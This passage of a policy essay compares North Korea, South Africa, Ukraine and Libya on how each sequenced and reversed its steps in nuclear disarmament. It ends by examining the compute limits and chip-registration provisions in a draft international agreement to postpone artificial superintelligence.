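| Six-Party Talks, 2003–2009 | Shut down and partly disabled the same plants | Fuel oil; removal from US sanctions lists | Giving up the weapons; full diplomatic relations |
| Summits, 2018–2019 | Paused tests and blew up test tunnels | Meetings with the US president; a pause in large military exercises | Dismantling plants and weapons; sanctions relief |

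### The freeze of 1994

The *Agreed Framework* (1994), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, gave North Korea one month to freeze its reactors and related plants under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the lost energy. It also promised to arrange for an international consortium to build light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling its old plants until the new reactors were complete.

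Before the consortium delivered the key nuclear components, the framework also required North Korea to let inspectors verify how much plutonium it had already made. A reactor is useless without those components, so the United States would still have had the valuable part to withhold. But this step was years away, and the two sides never reached it.

Until then, both sides could reverse almost everything. The United States could stop the oil at any time, though it could not recover what North Korea had already burned. *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) reports that North Korea kept the reactor and the reprocessing plant in working order. North Korea also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in a pond beside the reactor, which contained roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs.

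Neglect did more lasting damage than the agreement required. North Korea stopped maintaining the fuel plant, and corrosive chemicals ruined parts of it within about a year. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded after a visit in February 2008 that two larger unfinished reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, could not be salvaged. His account appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). If plutonium output rises in proportion to a reactor's power, those two would have made about 300 kilograms a year, 50 times as much as the small reactor.

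Both governments had complaints by 2002. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August of that year, too late to meet the 2003 target, and oil shipments had often been late. The framework was an executive agreement rather than a treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains, and Congress had been reluctant to pay for it.

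The United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to carry out a declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. American officials said that North Korean officials had admitted to the programme in October 2002, but North Korea denied this.

The consortium then suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. That month American satellite images showed trucks moving fuel rods at Yongbyon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003). The reactor was running again early that year. North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 stored rods by the middle of 2003.

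North Korea therefore undid an eight-year freeze in weeks or months. Without the freeze, though, the small reactor could have made about 48 kilograms of plutonium in those years, enough for about eight bombs, and the larger ones could have made far more. Hecker has since argued that Washington gave up real limits on plutonium because of a uranium programme that was still years from producing bomb fuel. Supporters of the American decision thought that continuing the oil shipments would reward cheating. But oil was the only large benefit arriving regularly, so once it stopped, the United States had little left to withhold except reactors that were already years late.

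### Paying for disablement by the rod

New negotiations began in 2003 and also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The United States at first demanded complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement (CVID) before it would offer much in return. North Korea wanted a reward for each step. In a joint statement of September 2005, it promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the six governments agreed to proceed on the principle of "action for action".

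A dispute over North Korean money frozen in a Macau bank then held up the talks, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. It shut down the Yongbyon plants in July 2007. That October it agreed to disable them and declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. The other parties would supply aid worth up to a million tons of fuel oil. The United States would also move to end trade restrictions and take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

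American officials had developed the idea of disablement, which meant making a plant harder and slower to restart without dismantling it, after watching the quick restart of 2003. According to Albright and Brannan, the Americans proposed some measures that were effectively permanent, while North Korean officials said that destroying equipment belonged in a later agreement. Hecker's slides from 2007, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, record that North Korea wanted matching measures in return for anything harder to reverse. By September the chief US negotiator, Christopher Hill, was seeking steps that would delay a restart by about a year.

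The table combines Hecker's account of what North Korea did with options that Albright and Brannan describe.

| Plant | Main steps taken | Estimated time to undo them | Stronger options left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Cut cooling pipes, stripped the cooling tower, began unloading fuel | Up to a year, mostly to make new fuel | Neutron-absorbing powder in the core (over a year); drilling the reactor vessel (effectively permanent) |
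| Reprocessing plant | Cut two of four steam lines, removed machinery that brings in and cuts up used fuel | Months | Acid pumped through the pipes (over a year) |
| Fuel plant | Removed tanks, furnaces and lathes | Close to a year, including making new fuel | Dismantling key buildings |

North Korea could repair the plants at the same time, so these periods overlap. Hecker estimated in February 2008 that it would need 6 to 12 months to restart everything, or 12 to 18 months if it finished unloading the reactor and also sold or ruined its spare fuel. North Korea had stored all the removed equipment. Hecker called this a hedge, but he also believed its leaders had decided to end plutonium production for good if the other governments kept their promises.

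Wrecking the reactor immediately could have destroyed its graphite core, which inspectors might need to work out how much plutonium the reactor had made, just as investigators might need a model's original weights. Wrecking the reprocessing plant would have removed the equipment the North Koreans needed to treat the 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste held there. A ban on maintenance avoided both problems, because the plants would become harder to restart each year without anyone destroying evidence. A similar ban might make sealed data centres slower to restart, if the seals lasted long enough for the equipment to decay.

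Because the reactor had 8,000 fuel rods to remove, North Korea could match its steps closely to the aid it received. Workers first removed 80 rods a day, then slowed to 30 because the oil was late. By 14 February they had removed 1,440 rods, or 18%, while the other parties had delivered 200,000 tons of oil, or 20% of the promised aid. Schelling had recommended small matched steps like these, and they kept either side from getting far ahead on that part of the deal.

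Unloading the rods slowed a restart of the reactor, but it also put the rods where North Korea could reprocess them. Hecker recommended letting the North Koreans extract the plutonium under IAEA supervision and then shipping it abroad, since 12 kilograms of plutonium would be much easier to move than 50,000 kilograms of radioactive fuel. The United States opposed a similar plan because North Korea would hold more weapons-usable plutonium in the meantime.

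Keith Luse, a Senate aide who travelled with Hecker, found that North Korea was right about the late deliveries. The suppliers had run into administrative problems that the agreement had not allowed for. But North Korea had also missed its deadline for the declaration. It said it had 30 kilograms of separated plutonium, while Hecker estimated 40 to 50. Its officials denied having a uranium enrichment programme or any nuclear dealings with Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in September 2007.

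### The tower that the reactor did not need

North Korea handed over a declaration on 26 June 2008 and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day. Foreign television crews filmed the collapse. Sung Kim, the American diplomat who attended, called the demolition "a very important step in the disablement process", but North Korean media did not mention it, according to PBS (2008).

By then the tower was a shell, and Hecker's photographs from February, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2008* collection, show bare walls where the equipment had been. The chief engineer told him that rebuilding the interior would take a year, though Hecker thought it would probably be much quicker. Blowing up the outer walls added to the rebuilding time, which would matter only if North Korea wanted a tower.

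The reactor turned out not to need a cooling tower. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, told VOA that it could draw cooling water from a river, as the Syrian reactor had been built to do. North Korea did this when it restarted the reactor in 2013.

The cooling tower's demolition was filmed, but more important steps remained undone. Hecker's slides from after the demolition, also published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, list nearly 100 tons of unused fuel still in storage. He had estimated that selling the fuel abroad would delay any restart by about a year, and that bending the rods would delay it by several months. North Korea refused to do either without further American concessions. The slides also show that workers had left the reactor's control rod machinery until last and were by then unloading only about 10 fuel rods a day.

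### The quarrel over verification

After the demolition, the United States wanted North Korea to accept a plan for verifying its declaration before being removed from the terrorism list. Crail reports in *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* that North Korea replied that it had already done what the Americans required. Both sides had a point, because the October 2007 agreement had not made a verification plan a condition of removal, but a declaration that nobody could check was worth little.

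North Korea stopped disabling its plants in August 2008, after completing eight of the 11 steps on the American list, and began preparing to restart them. In October the two governments reached a partly verbal agreement on verification, and the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. They then disagreed about whether inspectors could take samples from the plants. The December talks ended without a written verification plan, and some of the other parties withheld further oil.

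The rest of the agreement soon collapsed. North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 14 April and said 11 days later that it had begun reprocessing. By its own account, it finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of August, which would have yielded enough plutonium for about two bombs. Hecker's proposal would have removed that material if North Korea had honoured it, but North Korea could also have reneged halfway through and kept the plutonium.

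The reactor stayed off for another four years, much longer than Hecker's estimate of the minimum delay. This may reflect North Korea's priorities more than the effect of the disablement. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, in a building that had belonged to the disabled fuel plant. Two years earlier he had thought the country's enrichment work was probably far from commercial scale. He had advised the United States to keep pressing for a full declaration, but not to let that effort delay the end of plutonium production. His priority was reasonable given the known stocks, but uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, was more advanced than he had supposed.

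### The test tunnels and the Hanoi summit

In April 2018, Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests and said North Korea no longer needed its test site at Punggye-ri. In May, his officials blew up tunnels there in front of foreign journalists, but they did not invite independent experts, who could have examined how much of each tunnel had collapsed.

Workers had reopened an entrance to one tunnel by mid-2022. That November, the IAEA said the site was ready for a test and North Korea had rebuilt the road to another tunnel, according to Park, in *IAEA*. The site was still ready in September 2026, according to an EU statement published by the EEAS.

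The demolitions of 2008 and 2018 did less to limit North Korea than some steps that few people noticed.

| Step | Who saw it | Effect on North Korea's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Demolishing the cooling tower | Television audiences worldwide | The reactor later ran without it |
| Blowing up test tunnels | Foreign journalists | Workers reopened one within about four years |
| Selling or bending the spare fuel (refused) | Mainly inspectors | Would have added several months to a year to a restart |
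| Leaving two large reactors unfinished | Inspectors and satellites | Removed a potential 300 kilograms of plutonium a year |

Visible acts can still be useful because they show voters abroad that something has happened, and because a leader who carries one out takes some political risk at home. But the other side should base its concessions on how much longer a breakout would take afterwards. A state could blow up a data centre's cooling plant on live television and lose little if it kept the chips and had room for them elsewhere.

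Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June 2018. In their joint statement, Trump offered North Korea security guarantees and Kim committed it to work towards denuclearisation, but they set no timetable or order of steps. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea, which he could resume at any time.

At their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the plants at Yongbyon. North Korea's foreign minister said the dismantling would be permanent, cover both plutonium and uranium, and let American experts take part. In return Kim wanted relief from five sets of UN sanctions. Trump said this amounted to lifting the sanctions entirely. The foreign minister said North Korea had asked to lift only the parts that harmed civilians, but these covered most of its exports. The Americans also wanted action on sites outside Yongbyon, including an undeclared enrichment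 plant, and eventually on the weapons themselves. The summit ended early without an agreement.

The offer was more valuable than the tower or the tunnels because Yongbyon was North Korea's only source of plutonium, but enrichment elsewhere could have continued. Dismantling Yongbyon would take years, and 38 North's *A How-To Guide for Disabling and Dismantling Yongbyon* (2019) explains that the time and cost depend partly on how clean the site has to be at the end. Lifting the sanctions, by contrast, would take one vote. Restoring them would need the consent of Russia and China, unless the resolution included a snapback clause like the one for Iran.

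A smaller exchange might have suited both sides better. The Security Council could have lifted sanctions on some exports each time North Korea dismantled a plant, with the sanctions returning automatically if the work stopped. It is unclear whether Kim would have accepted, because North Korean officials had spent years asking for benefits they could keep, and this relief would have been easy to withdraw.

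### What North Korea has built since

North Korea has expanded both its plutonium and enriched uranium routes to a bomb. The reactor and reprocessing plant are operating again, and the IAEA has identified a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 groups of linked centrifuges, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). An enlarged plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, has also started operating. In the autumn North Korea extended its original enrichment plant again, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The IAEA monitors these sites by satellite because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

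North Korean officials now say the country's nuclear status is irreversible. In June 2026 a spokesperson called denuclearisation "an irreversibly finalised matter", according to Space War's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). In September a vice foreign minister told the UN that this status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). The foreign minister has since described the arsenal as a constitutional right, as Kim's *North Korea’s top diplomat denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization* (2026) reports.

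Neither claim is literally true. Technicians can take warheads apart, and Kim Jong Un's parliament would amend the constitution if he asked. The statements are better understood as an attempt to make it harder for himself to back down, since he would lose face by doing so. They also support a demand for recognition as a nuclear state, which could help North Korea argue for an end to sanctions.

The United States still maintains that it will give North Korea no concessions without full denuclearisation, according to Cole's *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (2026). Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, rejected talks on 4 November, accusing Washington of an "invariable hostile policy" (CNA, *North Korea signals little appetite for renewed US dialogue*, 2026). A month later, Trump again hinted at a meeting (The Korea Herald, *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N.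 Korean leader*, 2026).

### Everything first, or one step at a time

The case for demanding irreversible dismantlement at the start rests on what happened in 2003 and 2009. North Korea took oil and political concessions in exchange for steps it could undo, and it developed enrichment while bargaining over plutonium. Step-by-step exchange also left the warheads until last, and none of the three attempts reached them.

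But CVID required North Korea to give up its main protection in return for promises, such as an American security guarantee that the next president could drop. It corresponds to at least level four on the VERTIC scale, the elimination of all enrichment and reprocessing plants. North Korean officials, who often cite Libya as a warning, had little reason to accept that trade. While the United States insisted on CVID between 2003 and 2005, North Korea turned its stored fuel rods into bomb material.

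The partial agreements at least stopped plutonium production while they lasted, which demanding everything first has never done. That favours a step-by-step process, though it does not prove that North Korea would ever have completed one. The steps could have been better. Hecker had urged a quick move from disablement to dismantlement. The United States could also have offered more for the spare fuel and less for the tower, and made access to suspected enrichment sites part of an early exchange.

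Ending production first would have achieved the most when North Korea had only enough plutonium for a few bombs. If it stopped production today, it would still have dozens of warheads, and it would probably demand more in return for stopping.

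## States that gave everything up: South Africa, Ukraine and Libya

North Korea kept its warheads through three rounds of bargaining, but South Africa and Ukraine gave up all of theirs, and Libya gave up a programme that had not yet produced any. None of these last three has rebuilt what it gave up. South Africa disarmed without asking for anything in return, while Ukraine and Libya exchanged weapons or equipment for money, better relations and promises.

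### South Africa disarms in secret

South Africa's prime minister approved a small nuclear deterrent in 1974. When the government stopped production in November 1989, it had six finished devices, one of them suitable only for an underground test, and the uranium core of a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered his officials to dismantle them.

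South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, according to *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica* by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. Workers had taken most of the weapons apart by then, but returned the last of the melted-down uranium to the civilian nuclear corporation only on 6 September. The safeguards agreement that let inspectors in took effect ten days later. De Klerk did not tell the world about the bombs until 24 March 1993.

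No government had offered to buy out South Africa's arsenal, because South Africa had never admitted having one. The threat the arsenal was meant to deter had faded, since Cuba had agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study based on South African and IAEA documents, accepts the usual view that the end of apartheid was the immediate cause of disarmament, but it also treats the IAEA as a channel for American pressure. De Klerk may have wanted to keep the bombs from the majority government he expected to follow his own, though that motive is hard to document.

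The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on South Africa the day the country joined the NPT. American law made this relief depend on steps away from apartheid, such as freeing political prisoners, so it was not a reward for giving up the weapons.

The NPT did not require a new member to reveal weapons it had already dismantled. Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's nuclear corporation, later said the government had feared that an earlier announcement would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

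### How inspectors reconstructed the programme

The secrecy made the IAEA's work harder. South Africa listed its nuclear material in its 1991 declaration but did not mention the weapons, as Olli Heinonen recounts in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Inspectors then tried to account for the uranium-235 at the plant that had made the bomb uranium. All the uranium-235 that enters such a plant must leave in the product or the waste, or stay in the equipment, but the inspectors' first calculation did not balance.

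The inspectors went through thousands of operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down, and allowed for chemical losses peculiar to its design. By September 1993 the gap had shrunk enough for the IAEA to conclude that the plant could not have made much more weapons-grade uranium than South Africa had declared. The team also compared identification numbers on surviving weapon parts with the log books kept when the parts were built.

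South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons programme's classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech, and it had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme used, because officials considered the uranium ordinary metal. Kelley (2023), who worked as an inspector there, offers six lessons in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the first of which is that nobody should destroy evidence before others have analysed it thoroughly. Heinonen notes that the IAEA did not include South Africa among the states with no sign of undeclared nuclear material until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the first declaration.

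The inspectors also had to decide when a weapon part counted as destroyed. One of their tests was that restoring the part must be neither faster nor cheaper than designing or building a new one. The same test would work for AI chips, and a processor that had only been removed from its board would not pass it.

South Africa kept the uranium from its weapons. BusinessTech reports that about 220 kilograms remained at Pelindaba, the country's main nuclear site. That would be enough for about four more bombs like the originals, which used roughly 55 kilograms each. South Africa also still had the people who had built the bombs. It reached about level two on the VERTIC scale, because it had melted the cores but not disposed of the uranium.

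Other governments let South Africa keep its nuclear material because they trusted the new South Africa. Its neighbours could see that the government which had wanted the bomb was leaving office. Kelley points out that Libya was not trusted as much, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from there. The outcomes differed because of pressure from other states, since the IAEA's rules would have let either country keep its material under inspection.

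### Ukraine sends its warheads to Russia

Ukraine inherited its nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. They included about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined, and about 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads. These figures come from *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), an account by an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations.

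Ukraine's parliament declared in 1990 that the country would be non-nuclear, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster. Ukrainian leaders still wanted security, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling the missiles, and a say in how it was done.

Ukraine gave up its tactical warheads first. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers in March 1992, saying he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the warheads, but the transfers resumed within weeks. In May he told reporters in Washington that about half the warheads had left, and the next day he said that nearly all had. Pifer is unsure whether Kravchuk's own ministry had failed to tell him or Russia had moved them without telling Ukraine. Ukraine had received nothing for these warheads, and its negotiators were much more careful with the remaining ones.

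The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a new deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. The public terms are in the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), and Pifer describes two more that the presidents put in private letters.

| Date | Ukraine's step | What the others did |
|---|---|---|
| By May 1992 | Tactical warheads go to Russia | Nothing yet |
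| January 1994 | Agrees to send all the strategic warheads; privately accepts a deadline of 1 June 1996 | Russia promises reactor fuel and, privately, debt relief; the United States promises at least $175 million for dismantling |
| March–April 1994 | First 60 warheads leave | First fuel arrives |
| By mid-November 1994 | At least 200 warheads due in Russia | Fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium due in Ukraine |
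| 5 December 1994 | Joins the NPT | Russia, Britain and the United States sign the Budapest Memorandum |
| 31 May 1996 | Last warheads leave | Russia settles the debt relief for the tactical warheads, agreed at $400–520 million |
| October 2001 | Destroys its last missile silo | The United States helps pay |

Ukraine had to send Russia only about a tenth of its strategic warheads in the first ten months, or 20 a month, and would then need to send about 90 a month to meet the deadline. Russia was to supply fuel in return, but its atomic ministry could not afford to make it in advance. To help start the exchange, the United States paid $60 million early for uranium it was already buying from Russia. Ukrainian experts could watch Russia take the warheads apart.

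Both sides complained of delays, but the exchange worked. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the last trains, and the two governments settled it in time. Ukraine still had something to withhold during that dispute, but had nothing left after 31 May.

### The promises made in Budapest

The security promises followed a different schedule, because Russia and the other signatories would have to keep them indefinitely. The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (National Security Archive, 1994) has six short articles. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to attack it, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked alongside a nuclear state, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone else attacked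 or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The four countries would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

The memorandum contains no penalty for a breach and no duty to defend Ukraine. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. Ukrainian negotiators had asked for a treaty, but American officials resisted. The Americans also insisted on the word "assurance" rather than "guarantee". Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, and the Americans read a statement into the negotiating record to make the difference clear. Yet the National Security Archive holds a record of the January 1994 summit that includes a promise of "full guarantees of security".

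Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and instigated fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultation the memorandum provided for, and the American and British foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, was in the city but did not attend. The day before, President Putin had suggested that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

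The United States and Britain kept their main promise, which was not to attack Ukraine, and both later sent it large quantities of weapons. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022), the historian Mariana Budjeryn complains that they never presented this aid as a consequence of the memorandum. Doing so would have had little downside for them, and it might have made the next such promise easier to believe.

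### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

Many Ukrainians now regret the transfer, but they often assume that Ukraine had an arsenal it could fire. Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) is the fullest history of the decision. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) reviewed the book in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, and Budjeryn replied to them.

They agree that Ukraine could not launch the missiles. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and code needed to do so. Kravchuk had a veto of sorts, because the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine was supposed to wait for a spoken code from him, but this depended on the general's loyalty. Kravchuk also asked for a button that would block a launch, but his engineers could not make one.

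Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow still ran three central warhead stores, but Pifer recalled Ukrainian and Russian officers telling him otherwise. Budjeryn accepted the correction after reading a former missile commander's memoir. But Russia had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

Budjeryn thinks Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons with some effort. But the missiles would have suited Ukraine poorly, because the Soviet Union had built them to fly 10,000 kilometres or more to the United States, and most Russian targets were too close. Range would have been less of a problem for the bombers, which carried shorter-range cruise missiles.

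Maintaining the warheads would have been harder. Soon after independence, officers of the missile force told Ukrainian officials that the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and that many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and could not enrich uranium or extract plutonium. It got no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. According to Pifer, a full programme would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing.

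The political consequences might have been worse. Ukraine would probably have lost American aid, its new partnership with NATO and much of its international credit. Responsible Statecraft (2023) quotes Budjeryn as doubting that a Ukraine which had kept part of the arsenal "would be a country at all". This is speculation, but Russia and the United States were both determined to stop Ukraine from keeping any of it.

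Yuri Kostenko, who led the parliamentary group most attached to the weapons, believed that even missiles Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* recommends Kostenko's own history for the argument that Ukraine could have got a better deal. He may be right about the deal even if keeping the weapons was unrealistic. Russia had refused to bring the START I treaty into force until Ukraine joined the NPT, and Washington wanted the matter settled before a 1995 conference on whether to extend the NPT. Ukraine's bargaining power was therefore at its height in 1994. It made sense to trade the weapons away then, because that power would soon have declined and the warheads would have deteriorated.

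It is less clear that Ukraine asked for the right things. Some members of parliament wanted to keep the newest missiles and arm them with conventional warheads, which would have been harder to take back than a promise. Instead, in the late 1990s, Ukraine gave Russia some of its missiles and strategic bombers in return for further debt relief. Russia has since used bombers of the same types to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities. Pifer thinks the outcome could have been quite different if leaders in Kyiv had seriously expected an invasion, but Budjeryn found little sign that they did.

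### Libya ships out its programme

Muammar Gaddafi's government announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Secret talks with Britain and the United States had begun around the time American troops were preparing to invade Iraq, UPI (2004) reported. Fear of invasion was probably one reason for the decision, but Libya had also spent years trying to get sanctions lifted.

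Less than six weeks later, a transport plane landed in Tennessee with about 25 tonnes (55,000 pounds) of Libyan equipment and documents, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014). NBC News' *Libya gives up last nuclear-related equipment* reported that a ship followed in March with 500 tonnes more, including every centrifuge part Libya was known to have. The IAEA also watched Libya pack reactor fuel containing about 13 kilograms of uranium-235 for a flight to Russia. Within three months, almost the whole nuclear programme had left the country.

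The rewards came more slowly.

| Date | What Libya received |
|---|---|
| February 2004 | American diplomats return to Tripoli; the United States lifts its travel ban |
| September 2004 | The United States ends its main economic sanctions and releases about $1 billion |
| Mid-2006 | The United States removes Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |

Libya agreed to compensate the families of people killed when its agents bombed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, in instalments that depended on what Libya got in return. Each family would get $4 million when UN sanctions ended, $4 million when American sanctions ended and $2 million when Libya came off the terrorism list (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Gaddafi did not tie the handover of his centrifuges to rewards in this way. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that the State Department was not ready to take Libya off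 the list, even though the equipment was already in Tennessee. By November 2004, Gaddafi was complaining that he had been poorly rewarded and needed security guarantees, according to the Carnegie Endowment. He said this gave Iran and North Korea little reason to follow him.

Chemical weapons took longer to remove. Libya quickly destroyed some 3,000 munitions but did not begin destroying its roughly 25 tonnes of mustard agent until 2010. It had finished about half when the equipment broke down in February 2011, the month an uprising against Gaddafi began. His successors found mustard-filled shells that he had never declared. They finished destroying the mustard in 2014, and the last ingredients for chemical weapons were shipped to Germany in 2016.

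### The lesson drawn in Pyongyang and Tehran

Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi in March 2011. The UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

Within days of the first strikes on Libya, a spokesman for North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed the country into disarming with promises of security and better relations, then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in the same week that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West, and invited his audience to compare Libya's position with Iran's. In 2016, after its fourth nuclear test, North Korea again cited Gaddafi, along with Saddam Hussein, as a ruler destroyed after giving up his nuclear programme.

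The reply that Libya had no deterrent to give up is weaker than it looks, because Libya might have built one by 2011. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya’s Nuclear Update* (2004) put it years from a weapon, and Kelley calls the programme a failing one. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had a "gut feeling" that Libya needed three to seven years, according to *Nuclear disarmament of Libya*. Taken literally, that would have given Gaddafi a bomb by the end of 2010. He probably would not have managed it, since his Pakistani supplier's network collapsed in early 2004 and Libya had struggled to assemble the equipment it had already bought.

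The intervention also had causes unrelated to disarmament. There would have been no war without the uprising and the threat to Benghazi, and the Arab League had itself asked for a no-fly zone. But the West would probably have hesitated to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya, and that is enough to make North Korean officials wary of disarming, even if they don't believe the West was already planning the attack in 2003. North Korea had tested two nuclear bombs before the intervention, so the episode did not cause it to seek them, but it did give North Korea a persuasive reason to refuse when others proposed a similar deal.

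### Permanent assets for revocable promises

| State | Who moved first | Main return | Could others withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | South Africa, alone | An end to isolation, mostly for ending apartheid | Yes, but nobody had a reason to |
| Ukraine | Ukraine with tactical warheads; matched steps after that | Fuel, debt relief, aid and security assurances | Not the fuel or the money; the assurances at any time |
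| Libya | Libya | An end to sanctions, released assets and better relations | Yes, within a day |

In February 2011 President Obama again froze Libyan government assets with a single order, and American banks soon held more than $30 billion that Gaddafi could not access. He could not put equal pressure on Washington, because his centrifuges had been moved to Tennessee seven years earlier.

The goods and money these states received were the only benefits as permanent as their disarmament. Ukraine burned the reactor fuel it received, so no later government in Moscow could take it back. Security is harder to provide permanently. After a state hands over its warheads, its neighbour must continue to refrain from attacking, year after year, under leaders who may not have signed the agreement.

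South Africa did not have to rely on such a promise, since no enemy stood to gain much from its disarmament. Ukraine did, and it gave its weapons to the country it had most reason to fear. A formal alliance or foreign troops in Ukraine would have protected it better, but nobody offered either in 1994. Slower disarmament would not have been enough either. Even if Ukraine had spread its shipments over the full seven years that START I allowed, it would have sent the last warhead to Russia more than 12 years before Russian troops took Crimea.

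## Draft AI agreements: how they order their steps and how a party leaves

Ukraine and Libya gave up their weapons or equipment and then had to rely on other governments' promises. Under the most detailed draft of an AI agreement, by contrast, each member would keep its AI chips, subject to inspection, while it remained a member and would have to surrender them only if it left.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto changes to it.

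### What the MIRI draft asks of its members

The draft's main limit is on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

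Members could keep using older models that exceeded the limit, because developers have published the weights of many of them. The draft caps further training of these models at 10²³ FLOP.

Members would also have 120 days to register every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

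Under the schedule in an appendix, inspectors would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Getting to the smallest clusters could take two years, which seems to conflict with the 120-day deadline. Starting with the largest clusters is sensible, because one of 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, while one of 1,000 would need 12 days. But as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, working in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

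The last column below is a rough judgement of how reversible each provision would be.

| Provision | What a member must do | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Stop runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | A government order |
| Chip register | Report where its chips are, with serial numbers | Moving the chips, probably in view of satellites |
| Monitored sites | Admit inspectors and relocate small clusters | Expelling the inspectors |
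| Unverifiable chips | Switch them off | Days or weeks to restart them |
| Production limits | Make fewer chips than it could | Months or years to expand production |
| Research ban | Stop work on better training methods and chips | An order to resume, though the lost years do not come back |
| Scrapping chips | Destroy broken or surplus chips under supervision | Buying or making replacements |

Most of these steps are easy to undo. The register is a partial exception, because a state that leaves can take its chips back, but its rivals will still know where it keeps them. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since chips gathered at known sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A government that fears attack may refuse to register its chips for the same reason, as Iran refuses to disclose where its uranium is.

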